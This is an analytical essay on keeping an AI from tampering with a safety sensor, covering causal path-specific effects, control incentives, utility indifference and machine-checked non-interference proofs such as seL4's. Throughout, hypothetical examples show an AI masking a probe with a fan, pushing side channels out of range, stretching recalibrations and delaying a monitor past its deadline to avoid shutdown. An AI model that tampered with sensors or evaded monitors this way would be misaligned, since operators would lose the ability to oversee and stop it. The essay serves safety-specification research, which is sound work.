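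Operating ranges can also create a loophole. Heckerman and Shachter generalise their definition so that it applies only when the limiting variables lie in a stated set of values. A specifier could use this to exempt the probe from the rule when the surrounding air is above 25 degrees, where the probe's behaviour is poorly known. But an AI that can heat the air to 60 degrees can then escape the rule, so a separate requirement must keep the AI from pushing any side channel out of its range. A related rule in computer security allows information to flow between two parties only through a named intermediary.

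### When one variable lies on both kinds of path

A specification may need to forbid one causal path from an AI's action to its sensor while allowing others. Pearl's path-specific effects isolate the influence of chosen paths. The analyst selects some arrows in the causal graph and a reference action. Each variable responds to the action being evaluated along the selected arrows, but along all other arrows it receives the values its causes would have had under the reference action. The resulting change in the sensor reading is the effect of the selected paths. To ban those paths, the specification would require this effect to be zero.

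The choice of reference action can hide a direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, but it has one if aspirin is fixed at a higher level. Similarly, suppose a fan blows only when the vessel is hot. With the idle plant as the reference, the vessel stays cold in the calculation and the fan appears harmless, although it masks the heat as soon as the vessel warms up. Fixing T at each possible temperature in turn reveals the fan's effect.

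More fundamentally, experiments may not be able to determine a path-specific effect at all. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove this with two models that give the same results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects. Their numbers fit a plant that works in two steps. First, the AI sends steam towards a heating jacket through either an old pipe or a new one. Second, any steam that arrives heats the vessel, which is permitted, and leaks onto the probe, which is forbidden. The alarm sounds if the vessel is hot, if steam touches the probe, or if there is an electrical fault, which happens half the time. Whether steam arrives depends on the pipe and on the state of the plumbing, which has three equally likely states.

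| State | Plant 1, old pipe | Plant 1, new pipe | Plant 2, old pipe | Plant 2, new pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no steam | steam | steam | steam |
| 2 | steam | no steam | steam | no steam |
| 3 | steam | no steam | no steam | no steam |

In both plants, steam arrives two times in three through the old pipe and one time in three through the new one. Engineers will see the same frequencies in both plants whichever combination of the pipe, the steam and the vessel's temperature they set. They cannot send the same steam through both pipes in one run or observe the state of the plumbing.

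The forbidden effect is the effect on the alarm, through the leak alone, of switching from the old pipe to the new one. To calculate it, we keep the vessel as hot as it would have been with the old pipe but set the leak to what it would have been with the new one. The alarm then always sounds in Plant 1 and sounds five times in six in Plant 2. With the old pipe throughout, it sounds five times in six in both plants. The forbidden effect is therefore 1/6 in Plant 1 and zero in Plant 2, so a ban would rule out Plant 1 but not Plant 2, although no experiment can distinguish them.

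Avin and colleagues give an exact criterion for when this happens. Experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if some variable other than the action meets the following conditions:

- a selected directed path leads from the action to the variable
- a selected directed path leads from the variable to the reading
- another directed path from the variable to the reading is not selected

Steam meets all three conditions here. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because the calculation gives it different values on the two paths. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes the simplest case, in which the treatment affects a common cause of the intermediate variable and the outcome. If there is no recanting witness and the model's random terms are independent of one another, experiments can identify the effect.

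This is usual in a running plant, because the state after one action affects both later temperatures and later disturbances to the sensor. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses path-specific effects to train agents, but acknowledges that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. (The paper reverses the negation when it restates the criterion, although its example of such a variable is correct.) It notes that a simulation can still compute the effects if its designers add assumptions, and that milder assumptions sometimes give bounds.

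Like the simulation, a verifier can compute a path-specific effect from the world model's equations, but the answer may depend on parts of those equations that no test of the plant can confirm. In the steam example, the effect is half the probability that steam would arrive through the new pipe but not through the old one. If the engineers assume the two pipes work or fail independently, they get 1/18, which is wrong for both plants. With no assumption about how the pipes are related, the experiments show only that the effect is between 0 and 1/6. That range is enough to certify a ban with a tolerance of 1/6, but not an exact ban.

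Linear models are an exception, as Avin and colleagues note. Suppose each unit of the AI's valve setting adds 2 units of steam, and each unit of steam heats the vessel by 3 degrees but lowers the reading by 1 degree through the leak. The effect through the vessel is 6 degrees and the effect through the leak is −2. Engineers can measure each coefficient separately, then multiply the coefficients along each path. Control engineers often use linear approximations near a plant's normal operating point, but alarms with thresholds and valves that stick are not linear.

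A redesigned experiment may also help. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about causal routes so that future randomised trials can test them without setting the intermediate variable to a chosen value. It proves that its answers remain closely related to those of the older counterfactual approach, except when there is a recanting witness. In the steam plant, engineers could give the vessel and the probe's surroundings separate supplies and vary each one. They would learn how the rebuilt plant behaves, but not whether the original was Plant 1 or Plant 2.

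For a safety specification, the controlled direct effect is usually the better choice. In both plants, when the vessel is held cold, the alarm sounds five times in six with the old pipe and four times in six with the new one, so an ordinary experiment reveals the leak. The engineers can then seal it, which removes the forbidden path and the need to estimate its effect. Both plants satisfy limited unresponsiveness despite the leak, because steam always heats the vessel when it reaches the probe.

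### Repairs and recalibration

Some bypass paths are useful. If the probe has drifted and reads 2 degrees low, an AI that corrects the offset raises the reading by 2 degrees without changing the vessel's temperature, which violates the rule. JCGM defines adjustment as operations that make a measuring system give prescribed indications for given values of the quantity, so adjusting a sensor means changing M for a given T. Replacing a broken probe also changes M for a given T.

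Calibration is slightly different. JCGM defines it as establishing how indications relate to known values and then using that relation to obtain measurement results. Calibration need not change M if M is the probe's raw output, but loading a new correction curve does change M if M is the corrected temperature on the operator's screen. The specification therefore has to define M as either the raw output or the corrected temperature.

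The simplest exception is to let only people, or a separate system, adjust the sensor. If the AI has to make the adjustment, the exception should specify which reference the AI must use and how large a correction it may make. Melting ice is a convenient reference because its temperature is known to be close to 0 degrees without relying on another thermometer, provided the AI cannot tamper with the ice bath. But it checks only one point on the scale, so engineers need a second reference to detect a probe that becomes less accurate as the vessel gets hotter.

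Even an adjustment that is correct at the time can be tampering if, as with the seismometer, the correction outlasts the heat that prompted it. If the AI warms the probe by 5 degrees while adjusting it to match a trusted thermometer, the probe will read 20 degrees for a vessel at 25 after the heating stops, and the alarm will not sound. To prevent this, the exception must require every side channel to be within its normal range during the adjustment, and someone must check the probe again once the AI's equipment is operating normally.

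## Removing the incentive to control the sensor

All the rules so far restrict how the AI's actions can affect a sensor, but in a shared physical environment those actions can always affect the reading in some way. A different approach leaves that influence in place and removes the AI's reason to use it. In the heater plant, the AI ran the fan because it lost two points in training whenever the alarm sounded. Engineers choose how to score the AI, so they can remove that incentive even though they may not be able to keep every draught away from the probe.

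### When a reading is a means to an end

Everitt and colleagues test whether an agent has a reason to control a variable by changing only that variable to the value it would have had under a different decision, then checking whether the agent's expected utility changes.

Treat the heater and fan settings as one decision. Let M_d be the reading that some other decision d would have produced. Let U(M_d) be the utility if the reading were M_d but everything else followed from the decision the AI actually takes. This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one hypothetical question (what would the reading have been?) becomes the input to another (what would the utility then be?). There is an instrumental control incentive on M if, for every optimal policy π*,

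E_π*[U(M_d) | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o],

where o is what the AI observes before it decides. An earlier version of the work, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), spells out what the formula leaves implicit. For each optimal policy, a single possible observation and a single alternative decision are enough, as long as the two sides differ there.

The best policy in the heater plant runs both devices and scores 1. If we keep the heater on but replace the reading of 20 with 25, which the heater alone would have produced, the alarm sounds and the score falls to −1, so the incentive is present. The other two alternatives, leaving both devices off and running only the fan, don't reveal the incentive because their readings of 20 and 15 wouldn't set off the alarm.

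The definition requires that the agent can influence the variable and would gain from doing so. Carey and colleagues introduced the first condition because an older definition included any variable the agent would benefit from controlling. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

### A directed path through the reading

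A causal influence diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not by how much. The diagram admits an incentive if some set of equations consistent with its arrows produces that incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable M if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through M to a utility node.

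For one direction of the proof, suppose there is no such path. Then either no directed path leads from the decision to M, or none leads from M to utility. In the first case, M_d equals M in every state of the world, so replacing M with M_d changes nothing. In the second, M_d may differ from M, but utility does not depend on M. Either way, U(M_d) = U in every state, so the two expectations are equal.

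For the other direction, we can choose equations for any diagram with such a path so that the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. Setting M to 0, the value it would have had under decision 0, makes every later variable on the path 0, so utility falls from 1 to 0.

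This second half shows only that an incentive is possible. If the alarm threshold were 30 degrees instead of 24, no action in the heater plant could set off the alarm. The AI would then have no reason to use the fan, even though the path from the decision through the reading to utility would still exist. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one is present, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is.

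The absence of a path is also stronger evidence than the definition requires, because the first half of the proof holds for every policy, optimal or not. Suppose the alarm's only effect is to cut the heater's power, and the AI can earn its point by running a mixer instead. Masked heating and mixing both score 1, so both are optimal. Because the mixer's score doesn't depend on the reading, there is no incentive by the definition, but training may still produce masked heating. An engineer who checked the diagram would find the path from the reading to utility and would not clear the plant.

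### Sensors with consequences

People install a safety sensor so that someone or something will act on its reading, often by stopping the machine. If a stop costs the AI utility, the diagram contains the path

action → reading → shutdown → utility

and admits the incentive. This happens even if nobody includes the sensor in the AI's score. Suppose the AI earns a point for each hour of heating in a ten-hour shift and loses nothing when the alarm sounds, but the alarm cuts the power for the rest of the shift. If the heater runs alone, the alarm sounds at the end of the first hour and the AI earns 1 point. If the fan runs too, the AI earns 10.

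By default, then, an AI can have an incentive to control any sensor whose reading has consequences for it. The designers can rarely rule out the first arrow, from the AI's actions to the reading, because the AI and the sensor share the same surroundings. They could prevent the reading from influencing anything that affects the AI's score, but then the alarm could no longer stop the heater.

They could also compensate the AI for being stopped. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) reviews this approach, known as utility indifference. In the ten-hour shift, giving the AI 9 points whenever the alarm cuts the power would raise honest heating to 10 points, the same as masked heating. This removes the incentive but leaves the causal path, so a diagram can't confirm that the incentive is gone. That depends on the compensation exactly matching the loss. Carey also notes that such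 an agent may have no reason to preserve equipment used only for shutdown. Here, the AI gains nothing by disabling the alarm or repairing it.

Some incentives to control a reading are harmless. Suppose the original scoring applies, with two points off for an alarm, but there is no fan. The best policy leaves the heater off and scores 0. If the reading were 25, as it would be with the heater on, the score would be −2, so the AI still has an instrumental control incentive on the reading. But the only way it can act on that incentive is to keep the vessel cool, which is what the penalty was meant to encourage. Like the exact ban, the definition doesn't distinguish between changing the reading through the vessel and changing it by some other route.

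### Scoring an action with the sensor held at its default

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method for parts of the world they call "delicate", meaning hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. One reason they give for why a reward may be hard to specify is that a penalty can't be enforced if tampering disables the mechanism that would impose it. This applies directly to sensors, since a penalty for tampering with the probe has this problem if the probe supplies the evidence.

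Their solution, the path-specific objective, scores each action only by its effect on utility along the causal paths the designers allow, relative to a default action. If the designers exclude every path into the delicate state, an action's score is, up to a constant, the utility it would bring if the delicate state evolved as it would under the default. When later decisions also matter, the calculation assumes that the agent will follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

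For the heater plant, the default is to leave both devices off. The designers can hold the whole reading at its default, or hold only the fan's effect on the probe at its default and let the reading follow the vessel. Farquhar and colleagues do not apply the second option to sensors, but their definition allows it.

| Action | Ordinary score | Score with the reading held at 20 | Score with only the draught left out |
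|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater only | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fan only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater and fan | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the whole reading is held at 20, the AI gains nothing from the fan, since the heater scores 1 with or without it. This also removes the deterrent, so the AI heats the vessel whether or not the alarm will sound, and protection depends entirely on what happens after the alarm. Leaving out only the draught's effect on the reading keeps the deterrent, and the best policies leave the heater off. But the designers must know about the draught and model it, whereas holding the whole reading fixed also covers routes to the sensor that nobody has listed.

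To hold the probe's reading at its default, the designers need to estimate what it would have been without the AI's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods. For the probe, the designers could simulate the plant under a trusted controller, use a rule for how the reading normally changes, or freeze the reading at its present value. Simulation is the most principled method, but it requires a good model of the whole plant. Freezing the reading is the simplest, but if the AI has already disturbed the probe, the new default will include that disturbance.

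The estimate must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. If this condition holds, the incentive to control the sensor disappears even when the estimate is wrong. This is an advantage over banning particular paths, because experiments often cannot check whether such a ban holds. An inaccurate estimate may still lead the AI to make worse decisions in training.

Those worse decisions can still be dangerous. An AI that always plans with a reading of 20 plans as if the alarm will never sound, so it may start a reaction that becomes unstable if the power is cut halfway through. Carey describes a related method, causal indifference, which evaluates the agent's plans with the shutdown instruction set from outside, giving the agent a reason to prepare for either instruction. For the probe, the designers could include alarms among the default readings, so that the AI prepares for them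 without gaining anything by preventing them. Carey notes that causal indifference still gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

### Other ways to cut the path

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study agents that might tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a score. They treat tampering with the program's inputs, such as sensor readings, as a separate problem, but some of their remedies for reward function tampering suggest remedies for input tampering.

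In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has now. Its next action cannot change that function, which is already fixed. A counterfactual reward function is the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In both cases, the action the agent is choosing cannot influence the reward function used to score it. The equivalent for the probe would be to score the AI on the reading that a safe controller would have produced.

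Direct learning goes further: it scores the agent on what the designers care about and uses the available data only as evidence. For the vessel, this would mean scoring the AI on the true temperature T and letting it use the probe to estimate T. The reading could then affect utility only through the AI's later decisions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that in diagrams of this kind, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. An AI with that incentive would keep the fan off and the probe clean.

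Nobody observes T directly, so the designers have to specify how readings depend on it. The AI cannot check that relationship because its data never include T. An incentive to gather information can also be harmful. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

All these results also assume that the reward function, or the data it is learned from, is "private" to the agent and does not directly affect the rest of the world. A safety sensor that can trigger a shutdown violates this assumption. Even if the AI were scored entirely on T, a false reading could still change T by preventing an unwelcome shutdown. Path-specific objectives don't need the assumption because they hold the reading at its default wherever it has an effect, including in the shutdown system. This makes them better suited to alarms, but more of the calculation has to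 be done in a simulated plant.

### Interference without a motive

An AI with no reason to interfere with a sensor can still do so by accident. With the reading held at 20, running the heater alone and running both devices each score 1 point. If the fan's electricity use subtracts 0.01 points, the AI leaves the fan off. But if the fan also cools a motor, which adds 0.02 points, every optimal policy runs it. The probe then reads 5 degrees low and the alarm stays silent, just as it did when the AI had a reason to silence it.

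Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate state must be unlikely to do it serious harm. They compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type a command such as "Delete my_repo" helps to prevent accidental deletion, but it doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are safe from accidents but not secure against deliberate attack. A probe whose casing opens only with a special tool might qualify, but one in the path of a cooling fan would not.

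Stability is hard to establish because a single harmful example disproves it, and some behaviour will always harm a state that is by assumption easy to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues accept that whether a system is stable enough is an empirical question and a matter of degree. In their simulation of a recommender system, users' preferences drifted even when the system had no incentive to change them. Removing the AI's incentive to control the sensor therefore has to be combined with limits on how it can affect the sensor by accident, such as the limits on side channels described earlier.

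Carey defines an impact incentive, which also covers side effects. It is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. A diagram admits an impact incentive on M whenever directed paths lead from the decision to both M and utility, even if M is not on a path to utility. In a shared environment, almost every sensor meets this condition, so designers can seldom rule out the incentive by changing the objective.

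As Carey points out, penalising the AI for moving the reading away from its baseline creates an instrumental control incentive where there may have been none, because the AI now gains by keeping the reading at its baseline. In the heater plant, the AI would have a reason to turn the fan back on.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers a single decision, but most systems make many, and the incentive at one decision can depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens only for 9 followed by 9. Someone entering the code has a reason to get the second digit right only if they got the first one right. To rule out an incentive at one decision, Carey treats all the others as chance variables. If the resulting diagram has no directed path from that decision through the variable to utility, then none of his four multi-decision versions of the incentive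 can arise at that decision. This test is strict, because if the AI uses the probe to regulate the heater, there is a path from the reading through a later decision to utility. The test cannot distinguish an AI that keeps the probe accurate for that purpose from one that tampers with it.

The definition also applies to policies that are optimal for the stated utility. A weaker system may never find the fan trick. Training can produce a system that pursues some other goal, a problem that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave aside. If such a system needs the plant to keep running to achieve that goal, it has a reason to silence the alarm that a diagram of the training objective will not include.

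The diagram may be wrong or incomplete. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. Carey adds that other people may observe an agent's policy and respond strategically, creating routes of influence that the diagram doesn't show. For example, operators who see that the AI rarely sets off the alarm might raise its threshold, which would give the AI a reason unrelated to today's shift to keep the reading low.

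The verdict can also depend on how an analyst draws the system, even when the physical system and its behaviour stay the same. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, considers Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the total reward that each action will eventually bring. If the analyst draws the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of the world lies on a path from the decision to utility, so the diagram admits an incentive to control that state. If the analyst draws only the component that picks the action with the highest estimate, the action's effect on the future state is a side effect, and the diagram admits no incentive to control it.

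The heater plant can be redescribed in the same way. If the four ordinary scores, 0, −1, 0 and 1, are put in a table and the AI is described as a device that picks the action with the largest entry, no arrow leads from the reading to the AI's utility. By the test, the AI then has no instrumental control incentive. It still runs the heater and the fan together, because whoever calculated the scores included the alarm. Carey says that more research is needed on how to make the analysis less sensitive to such choices of description. Until then, a specification that relies on the absence of this incentive has to state where the AI's scores come from, and the diagram has to include any sensor reading used to calculate them.

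## Machine-checked proofs of non-interference in computer systems

Computer security researchers have tried for more than forty years to prove that one program's commands don't change what another program observes. Whether they do doesn't depend on how an analyst draws the agent, a choice that can affect whether an AI counts as having an incentive to control a sensor. The proofs concern software and idealised hardware, which are far easier to describe completely than a chemical plant, so they give a good idea of what an exact ban on influence can achieve in favourable conditions and what influence it still fails to prevent.

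### Deleting the AI's commands

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced non-interference for machines that several users share. One user does not interfere with another if, for every history of commands, deleting all of the first user's commands and rerunning the machine from the start leaves the second user's outputs unchanged.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the definition in a form that is easy to apply to an AI and a monitoring program. Let h be a history, purge(h) the same history without the AI's commands, and test(h, c) the output that the monitor gets from command c after h. The AI does not interfere if

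test(h, c) = test(purge(h), c)

for every history h and every monitor command c.

Suppose the AI and the monitor share a computer with one free block of memory. The AI's command "take" occupies the free block. The monitor's command "store" saves a sensor reading in the free block, or does nothing if the block is occupied. The monitor's command "count" outputs the number of readings saved.

| History | Output of "count" with one shared block | Output of "count" with a block each |
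|---|---|---|
| take, store, count | 0 | 1 |
| store, count | 1 | 1 |
| store, take, count | 1 | 1 |

Deleting "take" from the first history gives the second. With a shared block, the output changes from 0 to 1, so the AI interferes with the monitor. An engineer who tried only the third history would have missed this, because the AI acts too late there to change the output.

The AI interferes here without reading or writing any of the monitor's data, so a list of file permissions would not reveal the problem. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way for one program to affect another through something not intended for communication. The permissions themselves can form a covert channel. Rushby notes that two published rules of the Bell–LaPadula model, an influential early scheme based on permissions, let information escape because the model did not include its own permission table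 among the possible carriers of information.

Giving each program its own block of memory removes the channel but wastes space when a program has nothing to store. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* examines this conflict between security and efficiency in systems that share resources among users with different clearances.

For a deterministic machine, non-interference is the unit-level version of the exact ban. Any two histories that differ only in the AI's commands become identical once those commands are deleted, so they must give the monitor the same outputs. Security researchers usually want this property because one user holds secrets that another must not learn. Applied to a safety sensor, it hides the AI's behaviour from the monitor.

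### Two copies side by side

Non-interference is a hyperproperty, like the unit-level ban, so a verifier has to compare runs. It can do this by building a machine that contains two copies of the system. Both copies start in the same state and receive the same monitor commands, but only one receives the AI's commands. The system satisfies non-interference if the monitor's outputs from the two copies never differ. A single run of the combined machine can show a violation, so ordinary verification tools can check this requirement. However, the combined machine can have up to a million states if the original system has 1,000.

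The verifier also needs a way to cover histories of every length. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, as Rushby presents it, reduces the problem to single steps. The verifier first specifies the monitor's view, which determines which states look the same to it, and then proves three conditions:

- If two states look the same, any monitor command gives the same output in both.
- If two states look the same, they still look the same after the same command runs in both.
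- An AI command never changes how the state looks.

The two copies start out looking the same to the monitor. An AI command in one copy doesn't change how that copy looks, and a monitor command run in both copies leaves them looking the same. By induction, the copies look the same after any history of commands, and the monitor gets the same outputs from both.

In the machine with one shared block, the proof fails whichever view the verifier tries. If the view contains only the number of saved readings, a state where the block is free looks the same as one where the AI has taken it, but "store" makes the two look different, which breaks the second condition. If the view also shows whether the block is free, "take" changes the view, which breaks the third condition. Rushby proves that a suitable view exists for every machine that satisfies non-interference, so the method can in principle verify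 any such machine, although finding the view may take a lot of work.

### Influence through a named intermediary

Most useful systems need some influence between their parts. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network messages, which arrive at a component called Red and leave through one called Black. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit, but its address must stay readable, so the address travels through a separate bypass. Forbidding Red to influence Black would stop all messages, but unrestricted influence would let Red send them unencrypted. The designers therefore want Red to influence Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

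Rushby calls such a policy intransitive because Red may influence the encryption unit and the encryption unit may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. He adopts a definition by Haigh and Young that changes which commands the verifier deletes. A command from Red stays in the history if a permitted intermediary acts after it and before Black's output. Otherwise the verifier deletes it, and the deletion must not change Black's output. For longer chains, the command stays if later commands link it to Black through a sequence of permitted steps.

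In one example, a system has four users and three registers, u, v and x, all initially zero. The first user's command sets u to 1, the second's sets v to 2, the third's sets x to u + v, and the fourth's outputs x. The policy allows the first two users to influence the fourth only through the third. The system satisfies this policy because u and v affect the output only when the third user acts. If the fourth user's command instead output u + v directly, the first user could change the output from 0 to 1 before the third had acted, violating the policy.

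These definitions are easy to get wrong. Rushby argued that Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was incorrect, and that the theorem Haigh and Young offered for proving them was probably either false or of little use. He therefore had a computer check the proof of his own theorem. His theorem changes only the second unwinding condition. Under the new condition, when a component acts, what Black sees next may depend only on what Black and the acting component saw before.

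Limited unresponsiveness, which lets the AI change a sensor's reading only by changing the quantity it measures, resembles Rushby's policy but differs in several ways.

| Point of comparison | Intransitive non-interference | Limited unresponsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | A component that issues commands | A variable, the measured quantity T |
| Influence allowed | Once the intermediary has acted | Only where the actions give different values of T |
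| Separate requirement | The intermediary passes on only what it should | The sensor is accurate |
| How the rule becomes too weak | The intermediary also handles side channels | T also includes side channels |

The second row of the table matters most for sensors. In a simulation of the heater plant with the vessel as the intermediary, the AI's commands set the heater and the fan, and the vessel's next step then calculates its own temperature, T, and the probe's reading, M = T − 5F. The fan can affect the reading only after the vessel has acted, so Rushby's definition never deletes a fan command that affects the reading. The plant therefore passes, even though the fan masks the heat. It fails limited unresponsiveness because the fan changes M while T stays the same.

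Rushby treats what the intermediaries do as a separate problem. This approach works well in software, where the intermediary can be a short program verified on its own. In a physical plant, the engineers would have to model the vessel and the air around the probe as separate components.

### The seL4 proof

An operating system's kernel is the core program that divides the processor and memory among other programs. seL4 is a small general-purpose kernel written in 8,830 lines of C. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported in *seL4* a machine-checked proof that the kernel enforces a form of intransitive non-interference. They believed it was the first complete proof of this kind for the actual code of a general-purpose kernel. A comparable proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel, covers a hand-written model, and only a careful informal argument connects that model to the code.

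seL4 places programs in partitions, and the engineers who configure it decide which partitions may influence which. The threat model is severe. It assumes that every program in every partition is malicious, that they all work together, and that they know the code and configuration of the whole system. An AI that writes and runs its own programs therefore falls within the proof, whatever its motives.

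The exact property, nonleakage, applies to any two states of the computer that have the same scheduler state and the same contents in every partition that the policy allows to influence partition p over the next n steps. The scheduler is the part of the kernel that decides which partition runs next. Nonleakage requires the contents of p to be identical after n steps from each state. It does not prevent a partition from learning how many steps the others have taken, but this is harmless here because seL4 runs the partitions on a fixed timetable that all of them may know.

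Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage for an abstract specification of the kernel, then extended the result to the C code by relying on an earlier proof that the code does only what the specification allows. The earlier proof had taken about 25 person-years. The new work took 51 person-months over 21 months and produced 27,756 lines of proof.

The attempt to prove the property exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when the last access token for it disappears. A program that deletes its own token could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel by requiring spare tokens to be kept where no partition can reach them. They also ruled out all interrupts except the timer's, because the kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Both fixes restrict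 how engineers may configure the kernel, and the proof doesn't cover systems that ignore these restrictions.

The natural arrangement for a safety sensor is to put its software in one partition and the AI in another that can read the sensor's partition but not write to it. A related theorem about seL4 guarantees that nothing in the sensor's partition, including its calibration data and alarm threshold, changes while the AI's partition runs.

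### What the proof assumes

Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume a single processor and no devices that write directly to memory. Murray and Sewell (2013) soon extended the security theorems to the kernel's binary code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

The proof also assumes that the engineers configure the system so that partitions cannot communicate through external devices, which is harder to ensure in a plant. If the AI's partition controls the heater and the sensor's partition reads the probe, the two communicate through the vessel, as they should. A proof for the whole plant would have to treat the probe's signal as an input that the AI can influence, and show that the kernel adds no other route for that influence. The plant's engineers would still have to deal with the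 fan.

The hardware assumption also covers anything the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads. If the engineers forget to clear these registers when switching between partitions, programs can use them to pass data, but the proof may still succeed.

Rowhammer is a real example of the same gap. It is a weakness in memory chips that lets a program's use of its own memory alter data stored physically nearby. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on it by Onur Mutlu and Jeremie Kim when they discuss attacks on verified systems. In a typical model of a computer, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. A proof that the AI's partition never writes to the sensor's partition can be valid for that model and still fail to protect the sensor's data in a vulnerable chip, because the two partitions share physical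 hardware.

### Timing channels

The seL4 proof establishes little about timing because its model represents time only through the ticks of a timer. Murray and colleagues identify two timing channels that certainly exist. First, the kernel ignores interrupts while it carries out most requests, so a partition that makes a request just before its turn ends can delay the start of the next partition. Second, partitions can affect each other through shared caches, which are small, fast memories that keep recently used data. If the AI fills a shared cache with its own data, the monitor has to fetch its data from slower memory.

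Both channels can change the time at which the monitor finishes its work, although neither changes a value that the monitor stores. Security researchers worry about this because a program can measure delays to learn secrets. For a safety monitor, the delay itself can be harmful. If the alarm has to cut the heater's power within 50 milliseconds, an AI can defeat the monitor by delaying it for 60.

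The kernel can refuse requests near the end of each turn, but this requires knowing the longest time a request can take. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' overview of the seL4 proofs includes an analysis that puts a sound upper limit on the running time of the kernel's binary code. The kernel can also empty the caches between turns or give each partition its own share of them, but either measure reduces performance. Murray and colleagues doubt that engineers can remove timing channels completely on modern commodity hardware, and aim to reduce the channels' capacity to a level that suits the risk.

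Research on "time protection" aims to make preventing timing leaks a standard job of the kernel, as protecting memory already is. The kernel divides shared hardware among partitions where it can. It resets the rest between turns and waits until a fixed time before starting the next one, so that the next partition can't learn anything from how long the reset took. This works only if the processor lets the kernel reset everything that affects timing. A proof therefore needs a detailed account of the hardware, which software engineers often don't have.

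### Faithful implementations that leak

Engineers usually design a system in stages, starting with an abstract description and adding detail until they have working code. An implementation is a refinement of the design if it does only things that the design allows. Refinement preserves many safety requirements. For example, if the design never lets a vessel exceed 30 degrees, no refinement of it does either. But Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, warns that refinement tends not to preserve security properties.

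Suppose the AI sends one bit to a program, and the design says only that the monitor then receives either 0 or 1.

| AI's bit | Outputs the design allows | Output of one implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The design allows the same set of outputs for both values of the AI's bit, so it satisfies a definition of non-interference that compares sets of possible outputs. The implementation in the last column copies the AI's bit to the monitor. It is a correct refinement because the design allows each of its outputs, but the AI completely controls the output.

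The seismometer model had the same weakness, because it allowed a range of drift.

Murray and colleagues avoided the problem by using a stricter definition, under which the specification cannot leave open anything a program could observe. They had to rewrite the specification because the kernel sometimes based visible choices on details of its memory that the specification had left out. The rewriting took about 23 of the 51 person-months, and the information-flow proofs took 26. A kernel's designers can settle every visible choice because they write the code, but nobody can settle what the weather or a human operator will do.

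Researchers have proposed many other definitions of non-interference for systems whose behaviour is not fully determined. Ryan and Schneider, in *Process Algebra and Non-interference*, found that researchers had not agreed on one. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean attributes part of the difficulty to the proper treatment of causes, which he calls "very tricky". A specification that requires non-interference between an AI and a sensor is therefore incomplete without a specific definition of the term.

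### Is zero the right target?

In 2001, a computer security workshop held a panel on whether anyone needed non-interference (Ryan, McLean and colleagues, 2001, in *Non-Interference*). The speakers were John McLean, Jonathan Millen and Virgil Gligor. Price (2001), in *14th Computer Security Foundations Workshop CSFW 2001*, reports that it was the most eagerly awaited session, but that the expected argument didn't happen. Paul Syverson tried to raise objections, but nobody took them up. McLean argued that researchers had to understand basic principles such as non-interference before they could analyse security properly. That is a good reason to study non-interference, but it doesn't show that a working system has to satisfy it.

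In lectures from the same period, Ryan calls absolute security a practical impossibility. He compares computer security to the rating of safes, which manufacturers grade by how long they resist certain kinds of attack. Millen objected more directly to the exactness of non-interference in a later interview with Muehlhauser. He said that it forbids leaking even a fraction of a bit, but people want to know whether an attacker can set up a channel that works repeatedly and yields a large amount of information. He also had little evidence of how often attackers had used covert channels. For the years before 1999, he could cite only a statement by Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, that real attacks had occurred.

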